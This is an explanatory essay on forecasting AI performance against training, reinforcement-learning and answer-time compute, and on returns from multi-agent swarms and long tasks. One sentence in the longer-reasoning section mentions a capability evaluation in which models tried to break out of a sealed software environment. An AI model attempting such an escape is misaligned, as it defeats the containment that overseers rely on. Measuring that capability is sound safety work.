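Scores near the ends of the scale can also mislead. On a 200-question test with four options per question, a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer should score 26.5% if it knows 2% of the answers and about 29% if it knows 5%. Luck alone can move a score by about six points either way, so both results look like pure guessing even though the model knows more than twice as much in the second case. When the score finally rises beyond what luck could explain, progress seems to have begun suddenly. Near the top of the scale, progress can seem to stall while the model is still improving. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of questions, a model that reduces its error rate on the valid ones from 10% to 1% only goes from 85.5% to 94%.

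van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to measure progress below the floor. They gave models part of a worked solution, which makes the benchmark easier by an adjustable amount. In Delphi, a series of models trained with increasing compute, scores on GSM8K stayed near zero up to 10^22 operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 operations upward scored above 7%. The researchers then fitted one curve to all the scores, with and without help:

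score = max(F, l + (u − l)·σ(b₁·log₁₀ C + b₂·H + b₃)).

C is training compute, H is the amount of help, F is the flat floor, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

For their longest forecast, they helped the models differently, by letting a stronger model that could see the solution influence each token. Using Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 operations, they predicted the score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 points of its actual 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores predicted a score 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. They chose cases in which some models scored at the floor and others above it, where standard curves do worst, so the improvement would probably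 be smaller elsewhere.

A fitted ceiling also needs an independent check. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues, 2026) compared the quality scores of models trained to generate speech with those of real recordings. Some scores levelled off near those of real speech, as one would expect. For others, the best-fitting curve stayed below the level of real speech at any amount of compute. Real recordings show that higher scores are possible, so this lower limit comes from the training method or the fit.

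Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, have risen sharply in under two years. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8% on the full set, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The early scores were low partly because the exam's makers had deliberately rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer.

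The two scores do not measure returns to training compute, because Fable 5.2 could use tools and differs from the models of early 2025 in its training methods as well as its size. The exam's makers have also issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 68% on that version, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured in October 2026, belongs on a separate curve. Scores still vary widely between models, and some of the small Qwen models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested on a subset of the exam scored at the floor in the same month as Anthropic's announcement.

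When the score rose from 8% to 74.2%, a gain of 66 points, the odds of a correct answer rose about 33-fold. Another 33-fold rise in the odds would add 25 points, taking the score to 99%.

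## Fitting gains from reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program checks the answers, and each update to the parameters makes the successful attempts more likely. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a shift in effort from scaling up pretraining to RL, which produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. The returns to RL compute are less settled than those to pretraining compute. Researchers have fitted S-curves, logarithms and power laws to them, sometimes using nearly the same data.

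### The ScaleRL experiments

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour). Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps they tested it on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the share of correct attempts, called the pass rate. They fitted

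R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. Apart from the starting value, this is the Hill function, so the curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

The researchers combined the best training settings they found into a recipe called ScaleRL. In the longest run, they fitted a curve to the data up to 50,000 GPU-hours and then kept training to 100,000. The later pass rates stayed close to the extrapolated curve, which had a ceiling of 64.5%. They also fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of training for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and its results followed that curve when training continued to 45,000.

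For the long training run, the fitted midpoint was 10,909 GPU-hours and B was 1.70. These two values determine what share of the total gain, A − R₀, the model has achieved at each level of compute.

| GPU-hours | Share of total gain | Points added by the last doubling | Points added per 1,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,364 | 2.8% | – | – |
| 2,727 | 8.7% | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| 5,455 | 23.5% | 14.9 | 5.5 |
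| 10,909 (midpoint) | 50.0% | 26.5 | 4.9 |
| 21,818 | 76.5% | 26.5 | 2.4 |
| 43,636 | 91.3% | 14.9 | 0.7 |
| 87,273 | 97.2% | 5.8 | 0.1 |

The doublings of compute just before and just after the midpoint add the same amount of performance, but the later one takes twice as many GPU-hours. The gain from each additional GPU-hour starts to shrink at about 4,900 hours, when the model has made only a fifth of its total gain.

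The extrapolation test covered a stretch where the curve was nearly flat. According to the table, the model had made 93% of the total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, and the next 50,000 were expected to add less than 5%, which is at most 3 percentage points of pass rate whatever the starting score. The test could still distinguish a curve that was levelling off from one that rose by the same amount with each doubling of compute. The doubling from 25,000 to 50,000 hours had added about 13% of the total gain, and a curve that kept rising at that rate would have finished well above the results.

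### Why a sigmoid, and why not from the beginning

As an alternative to the sigmoid, Khatri and colleagues tried fitting the long run with the kind of power law that works for pretraining, R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. Fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 100%, although the run was levelling off near 65%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the ceiling to 74%. The sigmoid gave a ceiling of 64.5% from both starting points.

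Far above the midpoint the two formulas are almost identical, and a power law fitted only to the data from 30,000 to 60,000 hours recovered the right ceiling. In the middle of the run, however, the pass rate rises nearly linearly with log compute, and a power law can match this only with a small exponent and a ceiling far above the observed pass rates. Leaving out the middle of the run would fix this but defeat the purpose of forecasting high-compute runs from low-compute ones. RL runs also provide few data points, only about 75 for the fit to the long run.

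The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, or about one pass through the training problems. Less stable recipes often stalled or strayed from the trend in this period. Khatri and colleagues call the cutoff a heuristic. Including the early data hardly changed the fit to the long training run up to 50,000 GPU-hours, which had the same ceiling and steepness either way.

Leaving the early data out of the fit matters if the S-curve is read literally. In the standard version of ScaleRL, which uses a smaller batch, the gain per GPU-hour on the fitted curve rises only until about 1,400 GPU-hours, before the fitted data begin. Khatri and colleagues report that the model improved quickly and almost linearly during that period. The curve's slow start therefore comes from the formula and is not evidence that RL has increasing returns.

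### Ceilings that depend on the training recipe

Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61% by calculating the model's last layer in 32-bit precision. In their setup, some chips generate the model's answers while others update its parameters. The two groups run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The size of each update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so small rounding differences can distort the training. The higher precision reduced this mismatch. Someone with only the curve fitted before this change might have concluded that RL could take this model no further than 52%.

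Other changes mostly altered how quickly the model approached its ceiling. In one, the generating chips received new parameters immediately instead of waiting for a whole round of training to finish. This left fewer chips idle and made B larger, but the ceiling stayed about the same. Three ways of normalising the rewards gave similar results to one another.

A setting's effect on the ceiling can depend on the other settings. Khatri and colleagues took the finished recipe and reversed one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Nearly all variants reached similar ceilings, within the 2-point margin of error they had estimated from three repeated runs. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model here, although it still helped Scout. An older training objective called DAPO had given a clearly lower ceiling in the earlier tests, but restoring it here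 mainly lowered B, from 2.01 to 1.77.

Larger changes to the setup moved the ceiling again.

| Setup | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Larger batch | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Larger model (Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

After 5,000 GPU-hours, the standard setup has made 79% of its gain and the long-answer setup 18%. A developer who stopped both runs there would probably choose the standard setup, even though its ceiling is lower. Khatri and colleagues advise raising the ceiling first and working on speed afterwards. That is sensible for a company with a very large budget, but the standard setup is the better choice for a developer with only 5,000 GPU-hours.

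Some runs break down before reaching a ceiling. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers hit the length limit unfinished. A sigmoid cannot describe a fall in performance, so the ceiling it predicts means little for a run that is about to fail. The choice of test also matters, because runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their pass rate on the held-back problems was still rising.

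### Log-linear against log-sigmoid

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared Khatri and colleagues' formula, which they call log-sigmoid, with a log-linear one:

R = R₀ + b·ln(C/C_ref).

Here b is the gain per unit of ln C, and C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters twice, once on mathematics problems alone and once with 5,000 coding problems added. They fitted both formulas to the scores up to step 200, then extended training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute.

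Up to step 200, the sigmoid and the straight line fitted about equally well. Across two runs and five benchmarks, the sigmoid fitted slightly better in seven cases and the straight line in three, and the share of variation they explained never differed by more than four percentage points. The sigmoid has one more adjustable constant than the line, which makes a close fit easier.

Formulas that fit the data almost equally well can quickly diverge in their predictions. The table shows the scores that each formula predicts for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, using the published coefficients.

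| Training step | Maths only, sigmoid | Maths only, log-linear | Maths and code, sigmoid | Maths and code, log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.1% | 23.0% | 28.3% | 28.5% |
| 100 | 28.5% | 28.4% | 40.3% | 37.9% |
| 200 (end of fit) | 33.7% | 33.8% | 44.7% | 47.3% |
| 350 (end of test) | 36.0% | 38.2% | 45.5% | 54.9% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 51.9% | 45.8% | 78.5% |

The two runs started from the same model and differed only in their training problems. After step 200, the maths-only run mostly stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with coding problems flattened, and the sigmoid fitted better on the mathematics and planning benchmarks and on the average score. Forecasts were more reliable for mathematics than for coding and planning, where scores fluctuated more.

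Cheng and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the close match. In their simplified model, RL changes how often a language model picks each of its reasoning strategies, and the probability that it picks a valid one rises along a curve that both formulas approximate. The error of each approximation shrinks with the square of the range covered, so both fit well over a short enough range. They prove this for a single training problem, assuming that the language model's skill at carrying out a strategy has stopped changing.

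Cheng and colleagues' fitted ceilings were much less stable than Khatri and colleagues'. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the maths-only run had a fitted ceiling of 100%, the highest value the fit allowed, and the curve's midpoint was close to the last fitted data. The run with coding problems had a ceiling of 90%. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, that run's ceiling was 48.5% when the input was GPU-hours but 38.0% when it was training steps. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these ceilings describe the shape of the fitted curve and do not establish a long-run limit.

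A fitted ceiling is more reliable when the run has visibly flattened and fits to different parts of it agree, as in the long ScaleRL run. It then predicts one model's final performance on one test, given the same recipe and training problems. RL with a different recipe could exceed that ceiling. If the data stop near the curve's midpoint, the ceiling may not be a useful forecast even for that run.

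### Chess, error rates and games

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on human chess games, then trained them with RL on chess puzzles, giving a reward only if every move was right. Most runs were too short to reveal a ceiling, so the team did not estimate one and instead fitted a straight line to the score against log compute within each run.

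The slope of that line depended on pretraining. Models pretrained on more chess games gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and model size mattered less. Lower pretraining loss also predicted a higher score at a given amount of RL. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with a billion parameters, pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text. Returns to RL that look poor may therefore partly reflect a weak starting model. For their smallest chess model in this comparison, the best share of total compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

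The gain from RL depended on how success was measured. RL steadily raised the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt, but for the larger models it hardly changed the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) fitted the error rate instead of the score. Across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the error on held-out mathematics problems fell as a power law in RL compute, and the fits explained over 99% of the variation. Larger models had larger exponents, but the improvement faded beyond 32 billion parameters. Repeating the training problems up to 25 times did little harm, but 100 repetitions caused overfitting.

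This formula has no floor, which implies that enough compute would reduce the error to zero. The 72-billion-parameter model reached about 59% correct, too far from a perfect score to test that. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law whose ceiling could take any value, and the fit also put it at 100%, which was wrong. Tan and colleagues' law is better supported within the range they measured, where they successfully predicted the largest model's results from the smaller ones.

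Some of the longest successful extrapolations come from RL on video games. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents in two games, Starpilot and Craftax. The average game score did not extrapolate well, because designers set rewards by hand and a small advance in skill can earn a large reward. The researchers converted the scores to Elo ratings by comparing every pair of agents on the same set of game levels and counting the higher score as a win. The best Elo at each compute budget then rose in a straight line with log compute, and the line continued to hold at budgets up to 100 times larger than those used to fit it.

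Elo rose by 241 per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and by 224 in Craftax, so an agent should win about 80% of comparisons with one that had a tenth of its compute. Jones found a slope about twice as steep in Hex. Even so, Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting a scaling law in every RL environment. In Craftax, the best model size did not always grow with compute, which was not visible in the smooth overall trend.

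### What the AI companies report

Public statements from AI companies support a logarithmic fit. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that, on problems the model trained on, the rates of success in one attempt and of at least one success in 16 both grew log-linearly with the number of RL steps. For new problems, Meta claims only that improvement is smooth and predictable. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive said that the company sees log-linear gains from longer training on a wide variety of RL tasks, not only the mathematics contests on which other companies had reported them. He said that pretraining shows the same scaling.

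The comparison with pretraining is loose because the pretraining law describes loss, while these reports describe success rates, which cannot exceed 100%. The reports are good evidence that the companies' RL runs were still improving, but they don't show how close those runs were to leveling off.

Meta measured the input in steps, which also makes the returns look better than they would against compute, because each step takes more compute as a model learns to write longer answers. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, the fitted slopes imply that ten times as many steps took roughly 25 times as many GPU-hours. The gains were close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of either steps or GPU-hours, but a tenfold increase in GPU-hours produced only about 70% as much gain as a tenfold increase in steps.

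## Judging returns to compute spent while answering

A developer pays for training once but pays for answer-time compute on every question. The three main ways to use that compute are letting a model reason for longer, sampling many separate attempts, and having several copies of a model work together. With each method, scores often rise in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute and then flatten, but the amount of compute at which they flatten varies widely. Sampling more attempts can keep raising scores through thousands of attempts if there is a way to check the answers, while adding identical agents to a team often helps little after the first five or so.

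### Longer reasoning

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it writes, however hard the question. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more calculation and build on earlier steps, so it can split a problem into parts or notice a mistake and start again. Reinforcement learning encourages this. As *scaling laws* reports, the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote steadily longer answers during training, although nobody had told it to write more.

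The developers of another model, s1, measured the effect by controlling how long it reasoned. Accuracy rose with the number of reasoning tokens on two sets of mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions. On the competition problems, the gains levelled off after they had made the model continue about six times, because it began to repeat itself. *scaling laws* also reports a log-linear rise on a task with many steps, in which models tried to break out of a sealed software environment.

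Charts against tokens flatter the returns a little, because later tokens cost more than earlier ones. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, approximate the operations needed for one token as

2·(N + 2·layers·width·context),

where N is the number of parameters and context is the number of tokens so far. For a model built like Llama-3-8B, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the second term catches up with the first at about 30,000 tokens. Reasoning for 30,000 tokens instead of 3,000 therefore takes about 14 times the compute, not ten.

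### Repeated sampling

Language models choose each token partly at random, so the same model can answer a question differently each time. Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and measured *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves.

| Model | Test | Coverage, one attempt | Coverage, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite (fixing real software) | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
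| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

The best system at the time solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per problem. Making several attempts with a cheaper model could also save money. The DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems with five attempts at each, for $10.80 in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% with one attempt at each, for $51.

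Most of the curves roughly fitted −ln(coverage) = A/k^b, where k is the number of attempts and A and b are positive constants. Krajewski and colleagues used the same formula for benchmark scores, with training compute in place of attempts. When coverage is high, −ln(coverage) nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved, so that share falls as a power law in k.

A power law is surprising here, because the failure rate on any single problem falls much faster. If the model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, the probability that k independent attempts all fail is

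(1 − p)^k ≈ e^(−pk) for small p.

The failure rate on a single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If some number of attempts cuts the failure rate to a third, twice that number cuts it to a ninth. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this on individual MATH problems and showed that the power law seen across many problems comes from averaging over problems of very different difficulty.

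A simple mix of easy and hard problems reproduces the effect. Suppose the model solves half of a test's problems with probability 1/10 per attempt, a quarter with probability 1/100, an eighth with probability 1/1,000, and so on.

| Attempts | Failure rate, p = 1/10 | p = 1/100 | p = 1/1,000 | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 94.7% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 64.9% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 32.9% |
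| 1,000 | 0% | 0.004% | 37% | 16.5% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.005% | 8.2% |

Each group's failure rate drops to near zero within about two rows. After the second row, the overall rate only halves with each tenfold increase in compute, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. The overall rate falls more slowly because once the model has solved nearly all of one group, almost all the remaining failures are in harder groups.

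Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it is. For instance, if p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k, which is 1/(k + 1). Ten times the attempts then leave about a tenth of the failures.

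The power law ends if the test runs out of harder problems. If the example had only its first three groups, in the same proportions, the failure rate would drop from 5.3% at 1,000 attempts to 0.0006% at 10,000. If the model has no chance on some problems, coverage instead flattens below 100%. Every Pythia model that Brown and colleagues tried on CodeContests had zero coverage after 10,000 attempts, although a success rate of one in a million would probably have given the same result.

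The exponent depends on the spread of difficulty, so a forecaster can estimate that spread from a modest number of attempts per problem and calculate the rest of the curve. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested this method on artificial data with a known exponent, it was as accurate as fitting a line to the coverage curve but used between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the compute.

### Checking against voting

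A problem counts towards coverage if any attempt is correct, but a user still has to identify the correct one. A proof checker or software tests can do this automatically. Without these, developers often take a majority vote or use a *reward model*, a second model trained to score answers.

Brown and colleagues tested repeated attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH problems. As the number of attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When voting or a reward model selected the answer, the best result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

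Majority voting saturates because more samples only give a more accurate estimate of how often the model gives each answer. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that, as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of majority voting converges to a limit set by the model's distribution of answers. With enough samples, the vote picks the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, the vote is wrong, even if the correct answer also appears many times.

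Suppose every problem has two possible answers. The model picks the correct one 60% of the time on three-fifths of the problems and 40% of the time on the rest.

| Attempts | Vote, first group | Vote, second group | Vote, whole test | Perfect checker, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% | 52% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 53% | 88% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 55% | 99.9% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 60% | 100% |
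| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Voting lowers accuracy on the second group, so overall accuracy cannot exceed 60%. According to *Inference Scaling Laws*, weighting the votes with a reward model raises this limit as long as the reward model scores correct answers higher on average, but accuracy still converges.

Sampling with an imperfect checker also has a ceiling. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, it will accept about ten wrong answers for every correct one. More attempts add accepted answers of both kinds in the same proportion. Returns to sampling on hard problems therefore depend heavily on how often the checker accepts wrong answers.

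### Ord's cost argument

AI companies usually plot scores against the compute spent while answering, with compute on a logarithmic axis. In a Forethought essay, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that these charts make the returns look much better than they are. A straight line on such a chart means that compute must grow exponentially for the score to rise steadily.

Suppose a system scores 20% at $1 per task and gains ten points with each tenfold increase in spending. A score of 50% then costs $1,000 per task and 80% costs $1 million. The rise from 70% to 80% accounts for $900,000 of that.

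Ord's main example is OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. A version of o3 scored 76% at an estimated $20 per task and 88% at about $3,000, so 150 times the spending added 12 points. An untrained person could do the same task for about $3. The earlier o1 had scored at most 32%, but OpenAI never tested the two systems at the same cost and had tuned o3 for this benchmark, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the improvement came from a better model.

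Ord also notes that exponential cost is typical of brute force. The straight lines on OpenAI's charts for o1 looked like those Brown and colleagues got from simple repetition. Ord guessed that o1 was doing better than brute force, but the charts gave little evidence either way. A wide spread of difficulty among a test's questions can produce such a line by itself, as it does when scores are plotted against training compute, so the line may reflect the test more than the method. Ord recommends plotting a new system alongside its predecessor, brute force and human performance over an overlapping range of costs.

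One reply is that prices fall, which Ord took into account. He estimated that better algorithms and cheaper hardware together cut the cost of a given result about fourfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold fall takes five years, so o3's result would become affordable around 2030. In the example that gains ten points per tenfold increase in spending, the same rate would add six points a year at constant cost. Ord (2025) later noted that the estimated cost of the cheaper o3 setting had risen from $20 to $200 per task, but this was a correction to the estimate for an old result and isn't evidence about the trend in prices.

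Since then, costs on this benchmark have fallen much faster than Ord expected. In December 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task, and estimated that costs had fallen about 390-fold in a year. Developers have had plenty of time to train for ARC-AGI, so prices for other work may have fallen less. A buyer at any given moment still faces the exponential cost that Ord described.

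The other reply is that solving some problems even once is worth an enormous amount. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI put the compute cost in the millions of dollars, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026). That is far too much to spend on a routine question, but it may be a small price for proving a famous theorem, which nobody has to prove again.

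For a single problem with a perfect checker, returns to sampling need not diminish. If each attempt succeeds with a known probability p, the next one has the same probability however many have failed. At $10 per attempt and p = 1/10,000, a solution costs $100,000 on average, so the search is worthwhile if the solution is worth more than that.

Usually nobody knows p, and each failure is evidence that the problem is hard. For a problem drawn at random from the mixture above, the first attempt has a 1 in 19 chance of success. The next attempt has about a 1 in 320 chance after 100 failures, and about a 1 in 3,200 chance after 1,000. At $1 per attempt, continuing after 1,000 failures makes sense only if the solution is worth more than about $3,200.

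### Groups of agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, often using tools such as a web browser. Several agents can answer the same question and vote, debate one another's answers, or split a task under a coordinator. Large groups of agents are often called swarms.

Voting among identical agents is a form of repeated sampling, so it should saturate in the same way. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that the gain from each extra agent quickly fell towards zero. It argues that accuracy depends on the number of non-redundant sources of information, and that adding copies of one model barely increases that number.

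Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured that redundancy. They treat N agents as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones:

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)·ρ), with ρ = c·N^(−β).

Here ρ measures how strongly the agents' answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for complete agreement, and c and β are fitted constants. If β is 0, agreement stays the same as the group grows, and N_eff never exceeds 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, N_eff keeps growing, but more slowly than N.

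The experiments used groups of up to 30 agents, mostly built from small open models. On GSM-Hard, a set of hard arithmetic word problems, debate gave c = 0.57 and β = 0. When the agents revised their answers without seeing one another's, c was about 0.33 and β about 0.25. Those values imply the following effective numbers of agents.

| Agents | Debating | Working separately |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
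| 5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 (extrapolated) | 1.75 | 17 |

On two multiple-choice tests, the answers of 30 debating agents were only about as varied as those of 1.2 independent agents. Debate did improve accuracy, but nearly all of the gain came from letting the agents reconsider their answers. Reconsidering without debate raised accuracy by up to 18 points, and debate came within 3 points of that result. Of the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing models from different developers exceeded the ceiling.

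Adding agents can also make results worse. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rose to a peak and then fell as agents repeated or contradicted one another, while the number of tokens grew with the square of the number of agents. On logical reasoning, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell by 27.45% between one agent and eight. Results vary widely across the experiments collected in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025). One experiment found a significant drop between five and ten agents. Another found large gains up to five agents and marginal gains up to nine. A third, which used voting without debate, found modest gains up to 40 agents.

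These studies mostly used questions that one agent could answer alone. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested longer tasks that required tools, comparing single agents with teams of up to four in 260 configurations. Single agents and teams had the same total budget, so the experiment measured the effect of dividing compute among agents, not of adding more.

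| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | at least 57% better than the single agent |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | 11% worse |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

(The two comparisons given in words are relative to the single agent's score.) Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read company filings while another follows the news. The planning task is harder to divide because each step depends on the last. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps, while a team used much of its budget on messages about unnecessary jobs. Across all tasks and team designs, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%.

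Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to lower performance when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is rough. On office tasks, a single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and the best team still did slightly better. Their full statistical model also explained only 37% of the variation in held-out results. The newest AI models they used, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old.

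### Swarms, speed and harder problems

The clearest benefit of more agents is speed, but the speedup is limited because some steps must wait for others. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates a task as a network in which a step can start only when the steps it depends on are finished. If a task has 100 equally long steps and the longest chain of dependent steps contains 20 of them, no number of agents can finish it more than five times as fast as one agent.

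Swarms of agents are another way to spend compute while answering. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports Toby Ord's analysis, which found that using ten times as many agents helps only about as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. N agents perform like one agent that uses N^λ times as many tokens as each of them, with λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. A swarm of four needed about twice the total tokens to match a single agent, but could in theory finish in half the time. If λ stayed at 0.5, a swarm of 100 would match a single agent in a tenth of the time, using ten times the total tokens. If scores rise with the logarithm of tokens, a tenfold increase in agents raises the score by 50% to 70% as much as a tenfold increase in one agent's tokens would.

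In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argues that extra agents solve many problems faster but do little to make harder problems solvable. He compares the measured gains from adding agents with the gains assumed in models of rapidly self-improving AI. The measured gains are already far lower at 100 agents, and the gap becomes enormous when he extrapolates both to a billion. Naam concludes that even billions of copies of today's models would struggle to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless agents become much better at dividing up the work.

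Naam acknowledges that there is little data. The evidence is good that returns flatten when identical agents debate or vote in small groups, but it applies less to swarms that divide up a long project. Extending any of the curves to a billion agents goes far beyond what anyone has measured.

The Navier–Stokes proof shows that about 10,000 agents working at once can solve a very hard problem, but not how much the last 9,000 contributed. The agents worked for 88 hours, which adds up to roughly a century of work for one agent. There is no published run with 100 agents to compare it with, and OpenAI also used an unreleased model that it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Two mathematicians have also suggested that their own drafts, which they had entered into OpenAI's Codex, may have influenced the work.

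Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay on the blog Noahpinion, questions how much the argument matters while the underlying models are improving quickly. Ord's estimate is less pessimistic than Naam's. According to Clark, Ord had hoped to find a lower λ and thinks the value he found makes runaway self-improvement more likely.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, agrees with Naam that only so many researchers can work usefully at once, but argues that better tools can raise that limit. He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to build and test one improvement before starting on the next. An accurate simulator would let them test many changes in parallel. Copies of one AI model also share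 the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. But developers could eventually train agents that differ more in how they think than people do.

Trammell proposes an experiment to directly measure the point at which extra agents stop helping. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and compare their progress over a fixed period. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how far that point can move.

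## Judging what small gains are worth on long tasks

A long task gives an AI system many chances to fail, so a small improvement on each step can let it finish much longer tasks. Progress that shows diminishing returns on a test of short questions can therefore show increasing returns when measured by task length. Whether the financial returns also increase depends on what buyers need the work for.

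### From step accuracy to task length

Suppose a system gets each step of a task right with probability p, whatever happened on earlier steps, and a single mistake ruins the task. As with an exact-match answer of many tokens, its chance of completing all H steps is p^H. To find the length at which that chance has dropped to s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives H·ln p = ln s, so

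H = ln s / ln p.

A system that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has a 50% chance of completing about 693.

| Step accuracy | Gain since row above | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 9 points | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 points | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 points | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

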